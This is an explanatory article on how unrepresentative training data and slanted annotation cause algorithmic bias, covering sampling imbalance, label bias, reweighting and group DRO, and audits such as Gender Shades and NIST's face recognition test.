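# How unrepresentative training data and subjective annotation cause algorithmic bias

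## What is algorithmic bias, and how can training data cause it?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats or depicts groups of people, where people judge that difference unfair. Examples include hiring software that consistently ranks women below equally qualified men, and a translation program that refers to every doctor as "he" and every nurse as "she". Today such systems are mostly built with machine learning, in which a program derives rules from a large collection of examples called training data. People choose these examples and often label them with the correct answers. Either step can unintentionally introduce an unfair difference into the finished system.

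Algorithmic bias is a difference in how a system treats people that recurs and has an unfair outcome. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum required both conditions in 1996, in one of the field's first definitions. This excludes one-off mistakes and steady errors that wrong nobody. Statisticians use the word "bias" more narrowly, for an estimate that misses the true value in one direction on average. For example, a weather forecast that is two degrees too warm in every town has statistical bias but treats no group worse than another.

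A system can also be unfair when its output matches the facts. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Search results with 5% women would have matched that figure, but many people would still object that they reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women. Whether that was right depends also on what a search engine ought to show, not just on how many CEOs are women.

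Unfair differences do harm in two ways, which Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford described in a 2017 conference speech (Gizmodo, 2017). A harm of allocation withholds an opportunity or a resource, as when a bank's software repeatedly refuses mortgages to women. A harm of representation demeans or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone loses a loan or a job. Crawford's examples included Google's photo service, which labelled Black people as gorillas. A harm of representation can also lead to a harm of allocation. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees these advertisements when looking up an applicant may reject the applicant because they imply a criminal record.

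Harms of allocation are easier to measure than harms of depiction. Where each case has a right answer, researchers can compare error rates, the share of wrong outputs for each group, but a stereotyped depiction often has no right answer to check against. Research on language software has nevertheless concentrated on depiction. The survey *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) sorted papers by the harm their techniques address and listed four under allocation and about fifty under stereotyping.

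### From examples to a working filter

Most of the systems in question learn by a procedure called supervised learning. Suppose that a website wants a filter that hides offensive posts.

The developers first collect examples by deciding which posts the filter will have to judge (the target population) and drawing a sample from them, say 100,000 posts from the past year. If they find their examples by searching for swear words, or take them from a different site, the sample will contain too much of some people's writing and too little of other people's.

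An annotator then labels each post "offensive" or "acceptable", and the model learns to predict these labels. Annotators are usually people, though developers now often use another model. Sometimes several annotators read the same post, and the majority's answer becomes the label. The labels therefore depend on the judgement of the annotators and of whoever wrote their instructions.

For training, the developers set aside perhaps 20,000 posts and fit a model to the rest. The model is a mathematical function *f* with many adjustable numbers. It takes the text of a post, *x*, and returns an output, *f*(*x*). A loss function *J* scores how far that output lies from the label *y*. In the simplest version *J* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training program adjusts the numbers to make the average loss over all *n* training posts as small as possible:

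average loss = [*J*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *J*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)] / *n*

The formula does not account for who wrote a post or whether its label is correct. Every example counts the same, so a group that supplies a tenth of the examples has a tenth of the influence on the result. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start with the same procedure, but the label is the next word of an existing text, so no annotator is needed. Annotators later rate the model's answers.

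The developers then test the filter on the 20,000 posts that it has not seen. If the filter errs on 3% of the majority's posts and on 12% of the posts from a group that writes a tenth of the total, its overall error is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.9%. This low overall figure hides the fact that the filter errs four times as often on the smaller group's posts. Slanted labels are even harder to catch, because the same annotators usually labeled the test posts, so the filter is marked correct when it repeats their mistakes.

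The filter gives each new post a score, and the site hides posts that score above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off hides more abuse but also more harmless posts. Two groups can have the same error rate but be affected differently, if the filter wrongly hides one group's posts and misses abuse aimed at the other. The site's decisions may also affect later training data, because people whose posts keep being hidden may leave, and next year's sample will then contain fewer of their posts.

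### Representative samples and balanced samples

Complaints about "unrepresentative data" conflate two properties of a sample, representativeness and balance. Suppose that speakers of a minority dialect write a tenth of a website's posts. A representative sample contains groups in the same proportions as a stated target population, so 100,000 posts would include 90,000 from the majority and 10,000 in the dialect. The model would still have nine times as much majority writing to learn from. A balanced sample contains the same number of posts from each group, here 50,000. Because these proportions differ from the site's, they would distort an estimate of how many offensive posts appear there each day, but the model would have five times as many dialect posts to learn from.

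The expanded 2021 version of Suresh and Guttag's MIT paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrates the point with medical records. Pregnant people may make up only 5% of adults aged 18 to 40. A model trained on a perfectly representative sample of that population will probably be less reliable for pregnant patients, because it has fewer examples of them to learn from. More representative sampling cannot help, since the sample already matches the population. The problem is a sampling imbalance, a large difference between groups in the number of training examples.

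Some samples misrepresent their population. Data collected through smartphone apps can miss older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Records of an infectious disease may cover only the patients whom doctors thought ill enough to screen. A sample can also represent the wrong population, so calling it "representative" means very little unless the population is named. Data that describe Boston well may be a poor guide to Indianapolis, and Suresh and Guttag add that data from Boston thirty years ago will not fit the city today.

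### Random mistakes and label bias

All annotators make mistakes, but some mistakes matter much less than others. Let *p* be the probability that careful, well-informed readers would find a post of a given kind offensive, and suppose the filter hides a post when its estimate of *p* exceeds one half.

If tired annotators tick the wrong box 10% of the time, regardless of who wrote the post, then a post with probability *p* of being offensive gets the label "offensive" with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. This exceeds one half exactly when *p* does, so given enough examples, the filter hides the same posts it would have hidden with perfect labels. Suresh and Guttag note more generally that purely random measurement noise cancels out as the data grow.

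Suppose annotators correctly label the majority's posts but mark 20% of acceptable posts in a minority dialect as offensive. If a post in the dialect has probability *p* of being offensive, they label it offensive with probability *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which exceeds one half when *p* is above 0.375. A model that learns from these labels and removes posts with more than a one-half probability of being labeled offensive would remove a post with *p* = 0.4 if it were written in the dialect, but not if it were written like the majority's posts. The model can do this without any record of the writer's identity, as long as it can detect the dialect from spelling and vocabulary. More labels from the same annotators would make the model's estimate of the wrong threshold more precise without correcting it.

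The misreading is a case of label bias, in which labelling errors are more frequent, or lean in a different direction, for one group than for another. Annotators can introduce it without ill will. Suresh and Guttag describe a project on Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, for which the researchers hired people from the community as annotators. Some phrases that would be read as threats elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper. Label bias can also arise without annotators, when developers use a recorded quantity, such as arrests, as a stand-in for what they want to measure, such as crimes.

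The arithmetic is valid only if each post has a correct label. That is often doubtful when the label is for offensiveness, because sincere, well-informed people disagree about the same post, and someone has to decide whose judgment the label will record.

### How researchers came to look at the data

In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum classified bias in all kinds of software by its origin, without a separate category for training data. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes their three categories: preexisting bias comes from society's institutions and habits, technical bias from the limits of the technology, and emergent bias from the setting in which people use a system.

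Computer vision researchers also studied bias in datasets, though not out of any particular interest in fairness. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. Most of the collections aimed for variety, so the task should have been very hard. The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and was still improving as the training set grew. With only pictures of cars, from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection favoured side views, and another contained many racing cars.

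Because of these quirks, classifiers usually did worse on collections they had not been trained on. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. The average score was 53.4% on a classifier's own collection and 27.5% on the others. (The score, average precision, measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one.) But a classifier for people trained on ImageNet did better elsewhere than on ImageNet's own test images, because some of the other collections were much easier. Torralba and Efros named selection and labelling among the likely causes of the drop. Each collection contains more of certain kinds of image, and one person may label as "lawn" what another labels "grass". Their experiments did not compare groups of people, but they showed that a large collection gathered from the internet can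 still be an unrepresentative sample of the world, and that a good test score on the same collection will not reveal this.

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US commission that enforces employment discrimination law that software that learns from examples can discriminate for two reasons. First, prejudice may have shaped the past decisions used as examples. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, software trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. Second, the examples may be a skewed sample. If a firm has few older employees, and those who excel have different credentials from their younger colleagues, the software is unlikely to learn the value of the older workers' credentials. In both cases, the software treats its examples as correct because it has no other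 information.

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016), Barocas and Selbst argue that when data record past intentional discrimination, there is often no obvious way to correct the data for it. Also in 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the tables of numbers that much language software then used to represent words.

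By the end of the decade, "biased data" had become a stock explanation. Suresh and Guttag objected that it explained too little because it treated a dataset as a finished object and ignored the choices that produced it. They identified seven sources of harm. Historical bias occurs when data accurately record an unjust world. Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some group. Measurement bias comes from labels or other recorded quantities that are less accurate for one group than for another, or that mean something different for each. The other four arise after data collection, when developers fit a single model to groups that need different ones, choose a training objective that widens gaps between groups, or test on unsuitable data, or when people use the system for a purpose it was not built for.

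The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses too many heart attacks in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague is building software to rate job applicants from their résumés, using scores that human assessors gave to earlier candidates, and the software rates women too low. He adds many more women to the data, but the ratings don't improve because the same kind of assessor scored the new records. In the paper's notation, a function *s* draws the sample and a function *t* turns the quality of interest into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes *s* but not *t*. Historical bias is also hard to correct through ordinary data collection, though Suresh and Guttag say developers may be able to counter it by deliberately over- or under-sampling, which means training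 on data that don't match the world as it is.

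## Why do models make more errors on groups that are rare in their data?

A model tends to err more on a rare group because training lowers the average error, and a rare group has little weight in the average. With two groups, A and B:

average error = (A's share × A's error) + (B's share × B's error)

Training typically minimizes the average error over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. If group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, cutting A's error rate by one point lowers the average by 0.9 points, while the same cut for B lowers it by 0.1. This matters little when a change to the model helps both groups. But when a change helps A at B's expense, training can raise B's error rate by almost nine points to lower A's by one.

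### One rule for two groups

Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no" from a single number *x*, such as a blood test result. In both groups, A and B, *x* is spread evenly from −2 to 3. The right answer is "yes" when *x* is above 0 for members of A and above 1 for members of B, but the model must use the same threshold for everyone.

| Threshold | A's error | B's error | Average, 90% A and 10% B | Average, equal shares |
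|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 18% | 10% |

A fifth of each group has values between 0 and 1, where the right answer for A differs from the right answer for B. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 increases A's error rate by two percentage points and reduces B's by two. If A supplies 90% of the examples, the average error rate rises by 1.6 points. The best threshold is therefore 0, and all the errors are in group B. The best threshold would still be 0 if A supplied only 51% of the examples.

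When the two groups have equal shares of the sample, every threshold from 0 to 1 gives the same average error of 10%. Balancing the sample removes the reason to prefer A, but it can only move error from one group to the other.

A model could avoid these errors altogether by using a separate threshold for each group, but only if it is given each person's group or can infer it. Otherwise, it has to apply the same blend of the groups' thresholds to everyone. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) measured how well a classifier could infer patients' groups in eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a patient attribute. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, ranged from 0.642 to 0.986, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

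It would also need enough examples from B. Suppose the training program puts each group's threshold halfway between that group's highest "no" and its lowest "yes". With *n* examples from a group, the expected error is then about 1/(2*n* + 2). A sample of 100 people, 90 from A and 10 from B, gives an error of about 0.5% for A and 4.5% for B. A sample of 1,000 in the same proportions gives 0.06% and 0.5%. The gap shrinks from about 4 percentage points to less than half a point, although B is still 10% of the sample, because once each group has its own threshold, its expected error depends on its number of examples and not on its share of the total.

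### Three causes of a higher error rate

A model can make more errors on B because B must share a rule with A, or because B has too few examples to estimate its own rule accurately. The recorded features can also be less informative about one group. If the right answer for B depends partly on something nobody measured, so that one answer in ten is the opposite of what we would predict from *x*, B's error will be 10% even with the best threshold and unlimited data.

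Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, turned these three causes into a formula. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample. For each group:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the recorded features. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because the model's typical answer (the majority vote of all those trained models) differs from that best prediction. Variance is the error that arises because individual models differ from the typical answer. For yes-or-no answers, variance counts as negative wherever the typical answer is wrong, because departing from it then reduces error. In the threshold example, the shared rule gives B 20 points of bias, a sample of ten gives it variance, and the unmeasured factor gives it noise.

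A gap in bias can be reduced by using a more flexible model, a gap in variance by adding examples, and a gap in noise by finding better features. Chen and colleagues also proved that if noise differs between two groups, a model can equalise their expected errors only by using new information or making avoidable mistakes. Their analysis excludes slanted labels.

They then tried to separate the causes in real data. One model used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its false negative rate, the share of high earners it missed, differed between men and women, and the gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating to unlimited data still left gaps of about 4 points in the false negative rate and 8 points in the false positive rate. Men had the higher overall error rate, even though they supplied about two-thirds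 of the records. By one estimate, noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so men's incomes were probably harder to predict from these features.

Rarity was also a poor predictor of error in hospital data. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from the notes of their first 48 hours. Hispanic patients, who were 3.4% of the total, had the lowest error, below that of white patients, who were 70.8%. For cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. In a third dataset, of book reviews, predicted ratings were less accurate for books by women (a mean squared error of 0.358, against 0.224 for men). The learning curves suggested that more reviews of women's books could remove that gap.

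### Experiments that change the groups' shares

Error rates in an existing dataset seldom show why a model does worse on a group. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a model did worse on younger and older patients, who were also underrepresented in its training data, but their X-rays may be harder to read. Researchers can test the effect of rarity by training the same model repeatedly on sets of equal size, changing only the mix of groups.

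In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models on sets of chest X-rays with different proportions of women. They drew training sets of 48,568 images from a public collection of 112,120, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and tested each model on men and women separately for 14 diseases. They also gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease. Without this balance, a model can use sex as a shortcut to the diagnosis, as *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models for photoacoustic tomography* showed with data in which disease was more common in one sex.

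Models trained only on men's X-rays did consistently worse on women, and models trained only on women's did consistently worse on men. Even when one sex made up 25% of the images, models did significantly worse on that sex, on average, than models trained on a balanced set. But models trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex, which had twice as many images of it. Men and women therefore did not need conflicting rules, as A and B do in the threshold example. A model could learn much of what it needed for women from men's X-rays if it also had a fair number of women's.

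Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, reran the experiment on the same two X-ray collections, with training data that was 0%, 50% or 100% women. They kept one image per patient because some patients had contributed more than a hundred. The share of women still affected performance, strongly for some diseases. But in most cases the majority sex did not get better results, so shares were not the whole explanation. In one collection, models detected a collapsed lung better in men even after training only on women. In the other, the pattern was reversed.

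Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two-fifths of every image to remove the breasts, and results were still poorer for women. A popular explanation for the gap had been that breast tissue casts a shadow on the lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives this shadow as an example of what can make a task harder for one group, even for human radiologists. Weng and colleagues also trained models on one collection of images and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on one of the two collections, regardless of which was used for training, which suggests that the cause lies in that collection's test images or their labels. They suspected wrong labels, among other things, but did not identify the cause.

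Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They trained models to tell malignant from benign lesions, varying the share of women across seven levels from 0% to 100% and using about 3,500 training images each time. Their standard model did better on men when men were the majority, but sets with 75% or 95% women produced no matching advantage for women. The age mix made much less difference. Results were best for patients aged 50 or under whether they supplied 35%, 20% or 5% of the images, perhaps because wrinkles and pigment changes obscure lesions on older skin.

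These results are tentative. Raumanns and colleagues used only five random splits and ran no significance tests, their three age sets differed in size, and the patterns did not hold consistently on two outside collections. An earlier study of a commercial skin cancer model found no significant difference between the sexes, even though its training data was mostly male. Raumanns and colleagues suggest this was because the model was trained on over 150,000 images, which would fit the idea that the gap comes from having too few examples.

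The effect can also be small. In *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI images*, Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained a model to outline the prostate, using training sets of 24 patients in five different mixes of Black and White patients. They tested it on 32 pairs of one Black and one White patient, matched for age and prostate size. Results for both groups were best when the training set was half Black and half White. Overlap with the doctors' outlines differed significantly between the groups only when the training set contained no Black patients. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap, the gap narrowed by about 0.006 for every 25-percentage-point rise in the share of Black patients. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed modest differences.

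A model can perform much better on one group than another even when both are equally represented in its training data. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg and colleagues (2023) trained on equal numbers of men and women and got markedly better results for women.

#### How large should a small group's share be?

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, varied the shares of two groups in five datasets, including photographs, skin images, book reviews and census records. Average error changed little across a wide middle range of shares, but each group's error could change a lot. A developer could therefore often reduce error for the worse-off group with almost no increase in average error. At extreme shares, average error rose too. In a set of animal and vehicle photographs, it rose sharply once animals made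 up less than 10% of the training images.

They described each group's error with a scaling law:

group error ≈ *a*/*m*^*p* + *b*/*n*^*q* + *c*

Here *m* is the number of examples from the group, *n* is the total from all groups, and *c* is the error that no amount of data removes. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments. A large *a* means that reducing the group's error takes more examples from that group, while a large *b* means that examples from any group help reduce it.

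If the groups differ only in size, the law implies that even a developer who cares only about average error should give small groups a larger share of the training data than they have of the population. Each group's best share is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(*p* + 1). For a group that makes up 10% of the population, this comes to 25% of the training data if *p* is 1, and 19% if *p* is one half.

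The scaling law assumes that extra data from other groups never hurts. This is false when groups need conflicting rules, as in the threshold example, where ignoring B gives the lowest average error. Rolf and colleagues found that the assumption also failed for a set of skin images from several studies. Leaving out the largest study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

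The law is also hard to use for planning. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to ten separate pilot samples, each with 5,000 reviews of history and fantasy books, and used each fit to choose the two genres' shares of a new sample of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

#### Why do some shares matter and others not?

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict the effect. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and retrained the last layer on eleven different mixes of data, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, a model was equally accurate on old patients whether or not the retraining data included any. On skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the retraining data included none of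 them.

The gain from giving a group a larger share of the training data could be predicted from how differently the model represented the groups internally. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before it makes its final decision. If two groups have nearly the same distribution of these lists among cases with the same right answer, data from one group can substitute for data from the other. None of the usual explanations predicted the gain. Groups that had been rare in the original training data, or on which the model had initially performed poorly, often gained nothing from a larger share.

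Alloula and colleagues proved a limited version of this. They measured separation by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the distance is at most *ε*, changing the groups' shares of the training data can change a group's accuracy by no more than 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average group accuracy by about three points.

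These results do not show that demographic balance is unimportant. Before the experiment, the models had generally been trained on members of every group, including groups whose share was then set to 0%. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as strong. Coarse categories such as "white" and "non-white" may also hide groups whose share does matter.

### Reweighting, oversampling and worst-group training

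Developers who cannot collect more data can change how much each existing example counts. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a number, such as 9 for every example from B when A has nine times as many. Oversampling repeats B's examples until the groups are equal in size, and subsampling discards some of A's to do the same. All three replace the 90/10 average with a 50/50 one, but they add no information. Repeating ten examples nine times does not locate B's threshold any more accurately. A large weight also makes the result depend heavily on a few examples, which may be unusual.

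Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the goal of training. In place of the average error it minimises the largest group error:

choose the model that makes max(A's error, B's error) as small as possible

In the threshold example, group DRO picks 0.5. This halves B's error, from 20% to 10%, but raises A's from 0% to 10% and the average from 2% to 10%. A single threshold cannot lower B's error without raising A's. Group DRO does, however, protect against changes in the population. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) notes that minimising the worst group's error is the same as minimising the error under the worst possible mix of groups, because the average error can never exceed the worst group's error.

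#### What large networks do to the weights

Weighting training examples has less effect on large neural networks than one would expect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights clearly affected the networks early in training, but for most ratios the effect had vanished by the end. A network with enough adjustable numbers can eventually fit every training example, and once the loss on each is close to zero, multiplying it by a weight of 9 changes little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments with similar results.

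Group DRO has the same problem. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large network can have low error on every group in the training data and still do badly on at least one group in new data. Strong regularisation, which penalises complicated models or stops training early, narrows this gap between training and new data. It also restores some of the effect of ordinary example weights, although Byrd and Lipton found that this depends on the kind of regularisation.

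Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling (discarding some data from larger groups) or reweighting did as well as the leading specialised methods, took less time and needed no extra settings. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites earlier research in which subsampling the majority gave large models a low error on the minority, but giving the minority more weight did not.

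#### Gains and costs in tests

In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, group DRO lowered individual groups' errors on image data more than oversampling did. Both methods helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data, and added little once each group's share of that data was well chosen. Reweighting had little effect on two of the other datasets and made the book-review model worse.

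Newer tests are just as mixed:

- *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO improved average accuracy across groups on most of its datasets, which had only about 800 training examples each. Models became less confident, sometimes lost accuracy on majority groups, and took longer to train.
- *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) compared ordinary training with several robust methods, including a form of group DRO. On celebrity photographs, the robust methods raised overall accuracy from about 69% to between 81% and 91%. In three tests with pictures of birds, their accuracy ranged from 15 points below ordinary training to no better than equal.
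- In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a system for labelling passages of text, standard group DRO reduced the average loss across groups but lowered the two accuracy scores (F1) by 2.11 and 1.35 points.
- *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports a plain failure in speech recognition. The worst-served language was Cantonese, with a character error rate of 66.9%. Group DRO raised this to 105.4% and doubled the average over all languages, from 19.5% to 38.8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted characters count as errors.)

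The speech result shows a weakness of using loss to decide which group gets more weight. A group's loss may be high because its recordings are longer or its task is harder, and extra weight cannot fix either. The revised method in *CTC-DRO* therefore compares groups on recordings of matched length and keeps any one group from dominating training. Group DRO gives more weight to a group with high error regardless of whether the error comes from noise, bias or variance, the terms in the earlier formula.

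The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that helping the worst-off group may not narrow the gap between groups, because the others may improve by just as much. Some methods that aim for equal performance achieve it by making results worse for every group, which researchers call "levelling down". In medicine this could lead to deaths, so *OxEnsemble* (2025) recommends setting a minimum standard for the worst-off group instead.

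All these methods also depend on how the developer divides people into groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula and colleagues found that this choice could determine whether a method succeeded or failed. A dataset with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned people may still contain very few dark-skinned women, the group with the highest error rates in the *Gender Shades* audit of commercial face analysis.

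## What have audits of face, image and speech systems found?

Auditors test a finished system from the outside by giving it chosen inputs and checking its answers. This measures error rates for each group but seldom shows why they differ, since companies rarely reveal their training data. The best-known audits of face, image and speech software found large gaps between groups. The auditors mostly suspected that the systems had too few training examples from the worse-served groups, but in most cases they had to infer this.

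### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a photographed face as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China, sold the programs. None of the three companies stated in its documentation what data it had used for training.

The test needed faces labelled by skin type as well as sex. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can have very different skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk and which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). The scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white. It is also easy to misjudge skin in a photograph by one type, so they merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to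 VI into "darker".

They first applied these labels to two existing test collections. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, contained images of 500 public figures and was meant to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, was made for testing software that guesses sex and age. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

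Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type. The annotators inferred sex from names, titles and appearance, using only two categories because the commercial programs did.

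| Share of people in each collection | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

In April and May 2017 they ran all the portraits through the three programs. Each program did worst on darker-skinned women:

| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
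|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru describe these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make the women's figure the share of "female" answers that were wrong. The totals only add up if each figure is the share of that group that the program misclassified.)

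Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of each program's errors. Tests on the older collections would have missed most of these errors. If Microsoft's program had the same four error rates on a collection with IJB-A's mix of people, its average error rate, weighted by group size, would be 2.2%, about a third of the 6.3% in the table. IBM's would fall from 12.1% to 5.1%.

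### The second audit

Buolamwini and Gebru told the three companies about the results, and all three released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same portraits and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points within seven months. The rates were then about 17% for IBM, 4% for Face++ and 1.5% for Microsoft.

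The second audit also covered two companies that the first had not. Amazon's program misclassified 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women. Kairos, a smaller company, had error rates of 6.60% and 22.50%. Amazon's error rates in 2018 were about the same as those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier, so general progress in the technology is unlikely to be the only reason the companies in the first audit improved. Publicity probably contributed.

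### Was the training data to blame?

Unrepresentative training data may have caused the gap that Gender Shades found, and the paper is often taught as a case of it. But nobody outside the companies knew what data the programs were trained on, and the two older collections in the table were for testing. The explanation is plausible because public face collections of the time had similar skews. One standard collection of celebrity photographs was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Several other things could also have produced the gap.

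Photography is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap in error rates. Manufacturers often set cameras to expose lighter skin well, so a portrait of a dark-skinned person may contain less usable detail. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution than the African ones and less variation in pose. To check whether photo quality or pose explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The gap remained. Microsoft's program made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of the same group and IBM 33.1%. The comparison group was small, with about 27 lighter-skinned women and 64 lighter-skinned men, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

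Face++ misclassified the gender of 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. Poor photographic exposure could be a cause even though it should affect both sexes, because a program with only two options that tends to label unclear faces "male" will get the men right by default. The companies had chosen the cut-off between "male" and "female" themselves, and users could not change it.

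The second audit is better evidence against photography as the cause of the errors, because it used the same portraits. If new software could classify nearly all the darker-skinned women correctly, the portraits must have contained enough information. Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training data, with particular attention to skin tone, sex and age. This fits the sampling explanation, but Microsoft said it had also improved the classifier, so the contribution of the data is unknown. The companies also knew by then what kind of test they would face.

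Buolamwini and Gebru were cautious about the cause. They suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that were less common in the training data. That would still be a sampling problem, but adding dark-skinned people to the data at random might not solve it.

A newer test set makes such explanations easier to check. In November 2025, researchers at Sony AI published FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, in *Nature*. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented to this use. Participants described their own pronouns and ancestry, and annotators recorded details such as hairstyle, lighting and pose, so the researchers could look for features that might explain a gap in accuracy. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and the researchers traced part of this gap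 to the greater variety of women's hairstyles. A training set with equal numbers of men and women could still have too few examples of each hairstyle.

### Face recognition

Gender Shades did not test face recognition, though people often cite it as evidence about that technology. Face recognition software compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. When the software is used to unlock a phone, a false negative only means the owner has to try again, but a false positive lets a stranger in. In a police search, a false positive can lead to a false accusation.

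*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported the largest audit of this kind. NIST, which tests algorithms that companies submit, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

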